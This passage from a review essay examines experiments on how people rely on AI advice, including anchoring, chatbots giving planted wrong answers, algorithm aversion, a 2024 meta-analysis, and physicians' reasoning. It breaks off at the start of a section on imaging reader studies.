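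How people should use a score depends on what they know about its accuracy, and in some experiments the researchers misinform them. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues did so in the pass-or-fail experiment already mentioned, from *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020, final version 2022). Their model, a logistic regression, based its advice on ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures. The researchers told the workers that the model was 85% accurate. The workers first practised on 15 students, learning the right answer after each one, and the researchers picked these cases to match the 85% figure. The model's real accuracy on new students was 66.5%. The researchers then reversed eight correct predictions among the 36 in the test, which left the advice right 58.3% of the time.

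The 47 workers had between 10 and 25 seconds for each student. They rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. Rastogi and colleagues concluded that extra time helps people adjust away from an anchor. The evidence is weak, since the 95% confidence interval for the effect of each extra second runs from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points. Collins adds that a rejection does not show that a worker adjusted from an anchor. The workers may have accepted the advice unless they saw a clear reason not to, and more time gave them more chance to find one.

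In a second experiment, 479 workers had information the model lacked, because they saw all ten facts and it used only seven. The researchers again described the model as 85% accurate, but it was right on 60% of the 40 test cases. When the model was wrong and had low confidence, workers without advice got 61.8% of cases right, while three groups with advice got only 36% to 38%. A fourth group, which had extra time for these cases and a note that the model's confidence was low, got 43.8%. Rastogi and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy to anchoring bias.

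Their paper also contains a formal definition of that bias, which helps in judging the claim. They describe a person's belief as a product of three terms:

final odds = (odds from the case)^α × (odds from the AI's advice)^β × (starting odds)^γ

For a perfect Bayesian, all three exponents equal 1. Someone with anchoring bias has a β above 1 and so gives the advice too much weight, and someone with confirmation bias has a γ above 1. The experiments use how often workers agree with the model as a proxy for β, on the reasoning that agreement rises with β.

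Agreement also rises with the accuracy that a worker attributes to the model, even if β is exactly 1. Advice that is right 85% of the time should multiply the odds by 0.85 / 0.15, or 5.7, while advice that is right 58.3% of the time should multiply them by only 1.4. If a worker is told that the accuracy is 85% and applies that figure correctly, an observer who knows that the true figure is 58.3% will infer a β of about 5, because 1.4 to the fifth power is 5.4, even though the worker has made no error of reasoning. This is Collins's objection in the terms of Rastogi and colleagues. Collins adds that the practice cases had confirmed the stated accuracy.

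The Bayesian benchmark supports him on the main result. Workers without advice were right 61.9% of the time. If the model had been 85% accurate, with errors independent of theirs, it would have been right in 78% of disagreements, so switching to its answer was sensible. The results that Rastogi and colleagues report imply that it was actually right in about 47% of disagreements. Out of 40 cases, there were about seven on which the model was right and a worker without advice was wrong, and about eight the other way round. It therefore hardly mattered whether workers followed the model or their own judgment, which explains why every group's average accuracy, with or without advice, was between 61% and 62%.

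The number of disagreements would not have revealed the deception either. A worker with 62% accuracy should disagree with an independent model with 85% accuracy on about 42% of cases. Workers without advice gave a different answer from the actual model on 38% of cases, so if anything it seemed to disagree less often than a model with the promised accuracy would.

The benchmark allows for mistakes in particular cases, since a worker who is sure enough of her answer should keep it. The reversed predictions in the first experiment were cases of medium difficulty in which the facts supported the opposite answer, and workers given 10 seconds still agreed with about half of them. Whether this was an error depends on how sure they would have been without the advice. The experiment did not record this because the advice was on the screen from the start.

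### Chatbots that give wrong answers

More recent experiments replace the statistical model with a chatbot, which answers in fluent prose and often adds a reason. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three main experiments and a small online replication, with 1,372 people and 9,593 answers in total. They used seven reasoning questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10.

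Participants could consult GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model much weaker than those of late 2026. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short justification. In the first experiment, 359 people took part in a university laboratory. Those without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with it answered 71.0% correctly when it gave right answers and 31.5% when it gave wrong ones. They were also more confident than those without it (77% against 65%), although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

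People consulted the chatbot on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", by which they mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people working alone got 54% of the questions wrong, presumably often by giving the same tempting answer. If wrong advice affected only the people who asked for it, and they would otherwise have done as well as everyone else, the loss of 14 points across all questions becomes a loss of about 27 points on the questions where they consulted the chatbot, from 46% correct to 19%. On this rough estimate, the chatbot caused about a third of the errors on those questions.

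Following a wrong answer also does not show that a person failed to scrutinize it, because she might have checked the chatbot's reasoning and missed the flaw, as she might have missed it in her own. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best policy. Their participants had no reason to expect that the chatbot had been secretly instructed to mislead them. In this respect the experiment resembles that of Rastogi and colleagues, although Shaw and Nave did not state a false accuracy.

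Their third experiment comes closer to testing whether people respond to evidence of errors. Half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. The others got neither payment for accuracy nor feedback. Everyone answered one randomly placed question without the chatbot.

| Percentage of answers correct | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
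|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 42.4 | 64.2 |
| Chatbot available and right | 68.5 | 81.0 |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 30.7 | 45.5 |

Payment and feedback together raised the share of the chatbot's wrong answers that people rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%, without making them reject more of its right answers. The participants had therefore become better at telling good advice from bad, not just less trusting. But they had also become better at answering the questions alone. Compared with working alone, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 12 points without payment and feedback and by 19 points with both. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on one unaided answer per person, but it does not suggest that the harm shrank. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of payment from that of feedback.

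Shaw and Nave's second experiment is relevant to the claim that people follow advice because they lack time. A limit of 30 seconds per question lowered accuracy both with and without the chatbot. But when people consulted the chatbot, they followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). Rastogi and colleagues, by contrast, had found that people with less time rejected fewer wrong predictions.

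In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (July 2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro looked at whether people answer at all, which the other experiments leave out. They asked 3,132 people in five experiments about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Texts online rarely mention such details, so language models tend to invent them. The advice came from StepFun's model Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers used because it got these questions wrong almost every time.

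In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. In a repetition with recorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the groups with no money at stake, access to the AI lowered the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. Where the researchers measured confidence, it rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. Some people who would have answered correctly alone evidently gave the AI's wrong answer instead. The same thing happened when the advice appeared automatically.

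Some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing if they declined to answer, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more than 50% sure. The third of the four numbered studies reminded people of this rule before every question. People without the AI declined 41% of the questions, got 27% right and got the rest wrong. People with it declined 8%, got 16% right and got the rest wrong. Over six questions, people without the AI would lose about 3 cents on average, and people with it about 36 cents.

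The money made people consult the AI less often, decline slightly more questions and give more correct answers. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but found no sign of this in three experiments.

The fall in "I don't know" answers could still have been sensible delegation, even though the advice was usually wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it could not, because the tool was unreliable, but what is sensible depends on what the participants knew, and they did not know which model they were using or how often it erred. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others, so someone used to models like these had some reason to trust an answer about a film. The experiments show that a plausible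 answer can displace both ignorance and correct knowledge, but they do not show that people's trust was unreasonable.

The strength of the effect still needs an explanation. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that in older research on human advisers, people typically move only about a third of the way toward the advice. Egocentric discounting may explain the difference. If people hold to their own answers because they know their reasons for them, they should hold on much less firmly to a vague memory of a turtle's colour.

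### Checking suggestions one by one

In many jobs, people review an AI's output rather than ask it for advice. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online workers check figures on greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. For each of ten tables, workers marked a suggested figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and made the errors resemble those of real language models.

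The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the other half. This made no difference to how they judged the remaining seven, though the workers may not have noticed the early errors. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% had no effect either.

Effort did affect how much workers relied on the suggestions. Those who had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer than those who could reject one with a click. They accepted more wrong suggestions, as the effort-saving theory of automation bias predicts, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was no worse, at 68% against 66%.

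Workers accepted some wrong suggestions mainly because they lacked the knowledge to spot the errors, rather than because they trusted the AI. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a company's emissions.

Beck and colleagues emphasise the workers' attitudes most. About 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey on AI a week earlier, and those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate. However, the design favoured sceptics because four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong. A worker who rejected every suggestion would have scored 57%, compared with 43% for one who accepted them all.

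The sceptics' advantage could reverse if the AI made fewer mistakes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a sceptic accepts 30% of wrong suggestions and rejects 30% of right ones, while an enthusiast accepts 40% of wrong suggestions and rejects 25% of right ones. If four in seven suggestions are wrong, the sceptic judges 70% of them correctly and the enthusiast 66%. If only one in ten is wrong, the sceptic still judges 70% correctly, but the enthusiast judges 73.5% correctly. Beck and colleagues did find that sceptics rejected more right suggestions, so their result may not hold for an AI that is usually right.

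### Algorithms that outperform people

When an algorithm is better than the people it advises, the more serious mistake is to ignore it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied this situation with statistical forecasts in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Participants chose whether their pay would depend on the future forecasts of an algorithm or of a less accurate human. They found that participants who had watched the algorithm make forecasts were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human.

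Dietvorst and colleagues explain that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. Someone who sees only the algorithm's errors may reasonably conclude that it is worse than she had thought. But a participant who saw the human do worse cannot justify her choice that way. Collins's objection to the work of Rastogi and colleagues does not apply here either, because these participants had seen the relevant evidence and chose against it.

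In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016, published in a journal in 2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people choose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. Some could not change the algorithm's forecasts. Others could adjust each one by a limited amount, change ten of them, or use them as they pleased. People chose the algorithm more often when they could change its forecasts, and their own forecasts improved, largely because more of them used it.

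Collins reanalysed the first of these experiments and compared the forecasts of people who had chosen the algorithm with those of the algorithm alone. When people could adjust each forecast by a limited amount, their changes made no difference to accuracy on average, but when they could change ten forecasts, their changes increased the error. Reluctance to use algorithms may also make forecasts worse outside the laboratory. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms. Many did not use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made fewer errors, though a survey like this cannot show that the algorithms were the reason.

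Other experiments found the opposite of aversion. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that people gave more weight to advice they believed came from an algorithm than to advice they believed came from other people, which they named algorithm appreciation. Bogert and colleagues found the same in their 2021 crowd-counting experiments, which had about 1,500 participants. In the first, weight on advice was 0.11 higher when the same advice was attributed to an algorithm rather than to 5,000 other people. The gap was about 0.04 wider for the harder pictures. In the second, the preference for the algorithm came almost entirely from the harder pictures. In earlier experiments, Logg and colleagues had found that difficulty had no effect, and another group had found that people relied less on algorithms as tasks became harder.

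Part of the conflict between aversion and appreciation comes from what people know about the algorithm. Bogert and colleagues' participants knew only that their algorithm had trained on 5,000 images, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had seen theirs make mistakes. Bogert and colleagues' third experiment produced both reactions. People gave the algorithm's advice more weight than the crowd's overall, but they discounted it more when it looked wrong. When the advice was double the true number, they cut the algorithm's weight by about 0.14 and the crowd's by 0.11.

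The studies also differ in what they compared the algorithm with. Bogert and colleagues used a crowd of strangers, while the 2018 experiments used the participant's own forecast. People tend to favour their own judgment over any adviser's, human or not, so someone can prefer an algorithm's advice to other people's and still give it too little weight relative to their own judgment.

### How the AI's accuracy decides which error appears

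These experiments can look as if they disagree about human nature, with people too trusting in some and too stubborn in others. Much of the difference lies in the opportunities that each design offers. In the scheme of Schemmer and colleagues, over-reliance requires a right first answer and wrong advice, and under-reliance requires the reverse. If a person's errors are independent of the AI's, the chances of these two situations are

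- **over-reliance possible:** her accuracy × (1 − the AI's accuracy)
- **under-reliance possible:** (1 − her accuracy) × the AI's accuracy

The table applies this to four of the experiments. The counts for the student grades come from the reported results and do not depend on an assumption of independence.

| Task | People right alone | AI right | Chances to over-rely, per 100 decisions | Chances to under-rely, per 100 decisions |
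|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, with COMPAS scores | 54% | 65% | 19 | 30 |
| Student grades, second experiment | 62% | 60% | 20 | 18 |
| Reasoning questions, first experiment | 46% | about 50% | 23 | 27 |
| Film questions, no money at stake | 28% | almost 0% | 28 | almost 0 |

The film questions could not have revealed under-reliance, because any influence of the AI was almost bound to count as harm. In Bogert and colleagues' first two experiments the advice was exact, so any resistance to it was almost bound to count as harm, and over-reliance could not have shown up.

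A rate such as "people followed 80% of wrong answers" does not depend directly on how many wrong answers the AI gave, so it is a poor guide to how often people will make that error with a better AI. If people are right 46% of the time alone and the AI is right 95% of the time, then in 100 decisions they have about two chances to over-rely, by giving up a right answer for a wrong one, and 51 to under-rely, by keeping a wrong answer when the AI is right. Even if they followed every wrong answer and rejected only a tenth of the right ones that would have corrected them, they would lose more than twice as many correct answers to under-reliance as to over-reliance. Caution about the AI's advice could still be better if the rarer errors from over-reliance were much more harmful.

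### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest attempt to combine such experiments, also finds that the relative accuracy of people and AI matters greatly. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It reports the results as Hedges' g, a difference in performance divided by the spread of scores, so that 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

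People working with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments in their collection shows both patterns with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate in both tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so the combination did better than either alone.

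The difference comes down to what happens when people overrule the AI:

combined accuracy = AI's accuracy + AI errors that people correct − right AI answers that people spoil

On the hotel reviews, people spoiled about four more answers per 100 than they corrected, but on the birds they corrected 17 more per 100 than they spoiled, even though the AI made only 27 errors per 100. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This would explain why the combination can be more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. If people mixed their answers with the AI's at random, the combined accuracy would fall between the two.

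Collins cites the meta-analysis to support his view that people usually give AI too little weight. When people working with an AI do worse than the AI alone, their interventions have done more harm than good on balance, so they would have done better by intervening less. They could also have done better by choosing more carefully when to intervene. An average effect size cannot separate the loss from intervening too much from the loss from intervening at the wrong times, but the method of Guo and colleagues can.

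The results also depended on the type of task. Human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as text or an image, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19) but not clearly different from zero, because it rested on only 34 results. Results still varied greatly after the researchers accounted for such factors, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular system.

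The collection also ends in mid-2023, before the chatbot experiments of Shaw and Nave and of Marcoccia and colleagues. Most of the AI systems in it were much weaker than those of late 2026. As AI becomes better than people at more tasks, more decisions will resemble the hotel review task, where people lost accuracy by overruling an AI that was more accurate than they were.

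## Studies of how an earlier opinion shapes the use of advice

Most of the experiments described so far recorded people's answers with and without advice, but not the reasoning behind them. In a smaller group of studies, researchers examine that reasoning by having physicians think aloud, tracking which facts they ask for, or measuring people's beliefs before and after they see an AI's output. They mainly want to know whether people who already hold an opinion judge advice on its merits or interpret both the advice and the case to fit that opinion (consistency-seeking).

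Consistency-seeking is hard to establish because an unbiased person also prefers advice that matches her own view. In the earlier example of a person who is right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 85% of the time, the AI is right in 71% of their disagreements, but when they agree, their shared answer is right 93% of the time. She has good reason to accept matching advice more readily and to feel surer afterwards. Consistency-seeking would show up as a larger difference between her responses to matching and conflicting advice than these figures justify, or as a change in how she reads the case itself, such as seeing a shadow on a scan as darker because the AI agreed with her diagnosis.

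### Agreement as a sign of accuracy

Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental-health professionals and psychology students written descriptions of patients, with assessments and triage recommendations from a mock AI system. Participants trusted and accepted the recommendations more when these matched their own initial diagnosis, which Bashkirova and Krpan call confirmation bias. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their own.

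An unbiased participant would have done both things, because accepting a matching recommendation requires no change of mind and an expert has less reason than a novice to give way. If an expert and the AI are each right 85% of the time, they are equally likely to be right when they disagree. To show a bias, the researchers would need to know how accurate each participant was alone and how accurate she thought the AI was, then find that she rejected conflicting advice more often than those two figures warranted.

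People often don't know how accurate an AI is. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people in that case judge it by how often it agrees with them. Online workers read about two people who had met at a real speed-dating event and predicted whether one wanted to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and answered again, without ever learning which answers were right. For the first 20 tasks, Lu and Yin picked cases on which most people in a pilot study had confidently given the same answer. The model matched that majority answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these tasks, depending on the group. Lu and Yin set the predictions by hand so that all three versions were right on 14 of the 20.

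All three groups saw identical predictions on the last ten tasks, but the 301 workers relied more on the model if it had agreed with them more often earlier. The highest-agreement group switched to the model's answer more often than the lowest-agreement group, by about half a standard deviation. This trend in reliance appeared both when the model's predictions were right and when they were wrong. Workers in the high-agreement group also thought the model was more accurate.

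The counts from the first 20 tasks show why agreement can mislead:

| | Model that always agrees with the majority | Model that agrees on 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Right where the majority is right (14 tasks) | 14 | 8 |
| Right where the majority is wrong (6 tasks) | 0 | 6 |
| Total right | 14 | 14 |

A worker who always gives the majority answer and believes she is always right will think the first model is 100% accurate and the second is 40% accurate. The two models are equally accurate, but the first makes the same six mistakes she does, so it can't correct any of them. The second could correct all six if she knew when to follow its advice.

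Agreement is still useful evidence under the right conditions. If the worker's errors are independent of the model's, she can work out its accuracy on yes-or-no questions:

model's accuracy = (rate of agreement + own accuracy − 1) / (2 × own accuracy − 1)

Someone who is right on 70% of tasks and agrees with a model on 58% of them can infer that the model is also right 70% of the time. If they agree on 90% of tasks, the same calculation gives an impossible 150%. Even a perfect model would agree with this person only 70% of the time, so any agreement beyond that must include shared mistakes. But the person can notice this only if they know how often they are wrong. The high-agreement group agreed with its model on 90% of the tasks, and the majority answer was wrong on six of the 20, although people felt confident about all of them.

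The workers may therefore have reasoned soundly from too high an opinion of themselves. Asking them to estimate their own accuracy as well as the model's would have shown whether the two estimates fitted the formula. A second experiment, with 466 workers, supports this reading. After the first 20 tasks, Lu and Yin told the workers that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of those tasks. Reliance then depended mostly on that figure, and earlier agreement no longer made a clear difference. People who were simply attached to their own opinions should have kept favouring the model that shared them. In practice, such figures can take years to collect, and a college that uses a model to select students never learns how the rejected applicants would have done.

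### Pathologists and advice close to their own estimate

When people estimate a number, advice can be close to or far from their own figure. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, had 28 pathology specialists estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The specialists first worked alone, then two weeks later saw the same images with an estimate from a real image-recognition model. The model detected cells very accurately in about half of the images.

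Rosbach and colleagues looked for "false confirmation", in which a wrong AI estimate supports a person's own wrong estimate. They analysed cases in which the specialist's first and final estimates and the AI's estimate all erred in the same direction. For every extra point between the first estimate and the AI's, the final estimate was 0.61 points further from the AI's. They acknowledge that this could happen without any bias, because someone who always moves 39% of the way toward the AI's estimate will leave 61% of the gap, whatever its size.

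Rosbach and colleagues therefore compared cases in which the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the specialist's first estimate with cases in which it was further away. In a statistical model of the final estimate, close advice had a weight of 0.60 and the specialist's first estimate had a weight of 0.25. When the advice was distant, it had a weight of 0.43 and the first estimate 0.47. A measure similar to weight on advice was also slightly higher for close advice (0.55 against 0.49), and specialists were more confident when the advice was close (3.87 against 3.24 on a five-point scale). Rosbach and colleagues conclude that confirmation bias caused the difference.

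Chance variation could explain some of the apparently greater reliance on advice that is close to the first estimate. Pathologists who estimate the same image twice rarely give the same number, and these specialists made their two estimates two weeks apart. Suppose one of them ignores the AI and answers 40% the first time and 45% the second. If the AI's estimate was 50%, she would score 0.5 for reliance, because she moved half of the way toward it. If it was 80%, the same change would score only 0.125.

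The researchers also chose the two sets of cases differently. They counted close advice only if it was wrong and everyone had erred in the same direction, but distant advice did not have to meet either condition. In both sets, they excluded specialists whose final estimates were within five points of the truth, including any who had recognized the AI's mistake. And when two estimates are never more than 15 points apart, their effects are hard to separate statistically.

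A control group that estimated the images twice without the AI would show how much of the pattern is noise. The researchers could calculate the same scores for that group, using AI estimates its members never saw. If the two groups' scores differed, the researchers would still have to check whether AI estimates far from the specialists' own were wrong more often, since giving those less weight would then be sensible. The specialists had also rated their confidence when they worked alone. Those ratings could show whether agreement with the AI made them more confident, or whether they and the AI disagreed more on hard images.

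Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to increase the bias. Instead, the figure given earlier as 0.61 was lower with a ten-second timer (0.56) than without one (0.65), which they interpret as less confirmation bias. But the specialists also relied more on the AI overall when the timer was running, and moving further toward advice leaves less of the gap, so the lower figure may be another measure of the same increase in reliance.

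The term "false confirmation" comes from a study by Rosenbacke of physicians judging the risk of recurring ear infections. It refers to cases where the AI confirms a physician's wrong diagnosis. These cases accounted for two-thirds of all errors in the study, and almost none of the physicians changed a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed. The physicians had already made these errors, but the AI's agreement can remove a chance of correction and make a physician surer of a wrong answer, perhaps sure enough to skip a further test.

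### Physicians thinking aloud

In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues (2021) recorded what physicians said as they made diagnoses. In the main experiment, 47 novices (medical students or people in their first year of clinical work) judged whether three patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). For the first patient, they saw only a CT scan. For the other two, they also saw a table of predicted lung values and a recommendation labelled as coming from an AI. The researchers had written the recommendations, one right and one wrong, and had told the novices that the AI was 90% accurate.

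The novices diagnosed 77% of patients correctly without the AI, 90% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. The researchers judged from the novices' spoken comments that 36 of the 44 who noticed the wrong advice had first reached the right diagnosis. Only 24 of the 44 gave the right diagnosis as their final answer, so at least 12 of the 36 abandoned a correct opinion.

Given what they knew, some deference was reasonable. If a physician is right 77% of the time and an AI 90% of the time, with independent errors, the AI is right in 73% of their disagreements. But the novices could also check. Two specialists had chosen clear-cut cases, and the scan and the lung values always pointed to the right diagnosis. What matters is therefore what the novices did once they noticed a conflict. Jussupow and colleagues distinguish five patterns, the first of which involves no conflict:

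| Pattern | What the physician did |
|---|---|
| Confirmation | Kept an opinion that matched the advice, having formed it from the data or from the advice itself |
| Belief conformity | Compared her trust in herself with her trust in the AI, then ignored or adopted the advice without looking at the case again |
| Self-justification | Went back over the data behind her own diagnosis and gave the AI's little thought |
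| System-justification | Searched the data for reasons why the AI was right, or for a fault that would explain why it was wrong |
| Active consideration | Checked both her own reasoning and the AI's answer against all the data |

The patterns differ in two kinds of self-checking, which the researchers call metacognition. In self-monitoring, a physician asks how sound her own reasoning is. In system-monitoring, she asks how the AI might have reached its answer and whether it can be trusted. Physicians who did only one of these tended to defend whichever answer they were examining. Those who did both and went back to the data usually chose correctly, whether the advice was right or wrong.

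One novice who showed belief conformity had correctly settled on COPD when she noticed that the AI disagreed. She considered the tool's accuracy and her own as a non-expert, said that in a clinic she would ask a specialist, and then went with the AI. Her reasoning resembles the rational benchmark for two advisers who disagree, except that she never looked at the scan again. Her deference to the AI is closer to automation bias than to consistency-seeking.

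System-justification looks much more like distortion. Another novice had listed several signs of COPD before he noticed that the AI had ruled it out. He then decided that the patient might have only emphysema, a kind of lung damage that can be a symptom of COPD. This answer was wrong, but it let him keep part of what he had seen without contradicting the AI. Other novices defended their own diagnosis by finding fault with the AI. One blamed a single lung-density value, and another wrongly thought that the software had displayed the scan incorrectly. They rejected wrong advice, but the same reasoning would have let them dismiss correct advice. They were about as confident as those who had weighed both sides, so a physician's confidence does not show whether she has weighed both sides.

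The 12 experienced radiologists showed most of the same patterns as the novices, though none based a first opinion on the AI's advice. They ignored conflicting advice more often, even when it was right. Ten of the 12 were correct without the AI, ten with right advice and eight with wrong advice. The group is too small to show whether experience protects physicians from wrong advice. Jussupow and colleagues also showed 21 other novices the advice only after the other data, and there too more physicians ignored it.

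People who think aloud may also be justifying a choice they have already made. The advantage of active consideration may be smaller in ordinary practice, where cases can stay ambiguous however long a physician looks. In the study, everything on the screen except the advice supported the correct answer, so looking again was almost bound to help. A more direct test of distortion would have physicians rate how strongly each finding suggests COPD before and after seeing the advice. If they give a dark area on the scan a lower rating after the AI advises "no COPD", the advice has changed how they read the evidence.

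### What doctors ask for and how they read it

Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022), in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, came close to such a test. Their research group had found in three earlier studies that family doctors diagnosed more accurately if they received a list of possible diagnoses at the start. Kourtidis and colleagues wanted to know why, and expected the list to make doctors less certain of their first idea and so readier to look for more information and change their minds. The lists supposedly came from a decision aid, but no AI produced them.

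In the first experiment, 194 British family doctors read about two patients. They gave a diagnosis for each and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. For one of the patients, they then saw a list of 18 or 23 possible diagnoses. After they received more information, some of it ambiguous, their certainty fell by 0.99 points with the list and 0.72 without it. They changed their diagnosis in 50% of cases with the list and 47% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Some doctors complained that the lists were long and confusing.

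The second experiment, with 248 doctors, used a list of 12 suggestions. Doctors could ask for up to seven more facts about each patient, such as family history, and rated how strongly each fact supported their first diagnosis. The researchers had written these facts to favour no diagnosis. Doctors asked for 4.4 facts with the list and 4.2 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Contrary to expectation, they rated the facts as more supportive of their own diagnosis when they had seen the list (5.8 against 5.5 out of 10).

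Kourtidis and colleagues suspected that doctors were finding their own diagnosis on the list and feeling reassured. In the third experiment, they removed the most likely diagnosis and gave the shortened list to new doctors. Among those whose first diagnosis was the most likely one, the share who later changed it was

- 18.0% without a list,
- 9.4% with a list that included their diagnosis,
- 18.9% with a list that left it out.

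The difference between the two lists was statistically significant. It is the best evidence in these experiments that suggestions can entrench an opinion, but it was one significant result among many comparisons. The doctors who saw the full list had taken part in a different experiment and had already judged another patient.

A doctor who felt reassured by finding a common diagnosis on a list of 12 would be overreacting, because the list would often include it even if it were wrong. If such a list includes the true diagnosis 95% of the time, and would include hers 80% of the time even if she were wrong, seeing it there should raise her odds of being right by a factor of only about 1.2. It also should not change how she reads the patient's other symptoms, so the higher ratings in the second experiment are stronger evidence of overreaction than a doctor's decision to keep her diagnosis. The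 effect was small, though, and in the third experiment it did not differ significantly between the full and shortened lists.

The ratings alone cannot show distortion, because the facts may not have been neutral. The facts included a normal heart tracing and the absence of blood in the stool, which make a harmless illness more likely and a dangerous one less likely. Doctors who suspected irritable bowel syndrome rated the facts at 7.3 on average, while those who suspected bowel cancer rated them at 3.2, but an unbiased doctor would also rate them differently for the two illnesses. Measuring the distortion would require comparing the participants' ratings with those of doctors who had not yet formed a diagnosis, as in the experiments on predecisional distortion, and these ratings are missing.

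A doctor's initial certainty predicted her behaviour much better than the list did. In the second experiment, each extra point of certainty was associated with about 8% fewer requests for information and about a third lower odds of changing the diagnosis. More certain doctors also rated the facts as more supportive. Searching less when more certain is reasonable, provided that more certain doctors are also right more often. Doctors in the experiments also had to write down a diagnosis and how certain they were early on, which may have committed them to both.

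### Explanations that people absorb selectively

*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) studied how people's beliefs change when an AI explains its predictions. In the first study, 607 laypeople decided whether to lend money to strangers who could repay it or keep it. They saw ten traits of each borrower, such as patience and competitiveness. They made ten decisions alone, then 20 with predictions from an AI trained on data from 1,054 people, and then judged the original ten borrowers again without the AI. One group saw only the AI's predictions, while the other also saw how much each trait had raised or lowered the prediction.

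While participants could see the explanations, they weighed the traits more like the AI did. They had given the most weight to agreeableness, which hardly affected the AI's predictions. The explanations reduced that weight by 45% and more than tripled the weight on competitiveness. These changes partly persisted after the AI was removed, whereas predictions without explanations left no significant change. In a second study, 153 German property experts estimated the asking prices of real apartments with similar explanations.

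The lasting changes were uneven because people absorbed explanations that fitted their existing beliefs more readily than those that contradicted them. Mistaken beliefs could therefore survive and even grow stronger. Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and that description is harder to dispute here than in the studies of acceptance.

Reasonable distrust of the AI does not easily explain this pattern. A property expert might be 90% sure that a balcony raises the price of a certain kind of apartment. She thinks the AI is equally likely to be good, and right about such things 95% of the time, or poor, and right 60% of the time. She should become 97% sure if its explanation agrees with her, and drop to 72% if it contradicts her. Agreement raises her odds from 9:1 to 31:1, and contradiction lowers them to 2.6:1, a factor of about 3.4 either way. Contradiction should also lower her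 estimate of the chance that the AI is good from 50% to 25%, but she should then give less weight to all its later explanations, including those that agree with her. If she instead gives agreement full weight and contradiction half weight, she will grow steadily surer even when the AI agrees and contradicts equally often.

One kind of asymmetry would still be sensible. If, according to the AI, a balcony halves the price of an apartment, she may reasonably suspect a malfunction and ignore only that explanation. Researchers could allow for this by asking her, before and after each explanation, what she thinks a balcony is worth, how sure she is, and how reliable she considers the AI. They could then compare the change in her belief with the change her answers imply.

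## Reader studies in medical imaging

Medical images suit research on reliance because many doctors can read the same ones, and researchers can check every answer against a known diagnosis. That diagnosis may come from a biopsy, years of follow-up or, where no definitive test exists, a panel of experts. Researchers can withhold the AI's output from some readings to see how doctors do alone, or falsify it to get enough errors to study. Showing a real AI's output unchanged makes the errors realistic, but they are rare unless researchers pick images the AI got wrong.

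### Right and wrong suggestions

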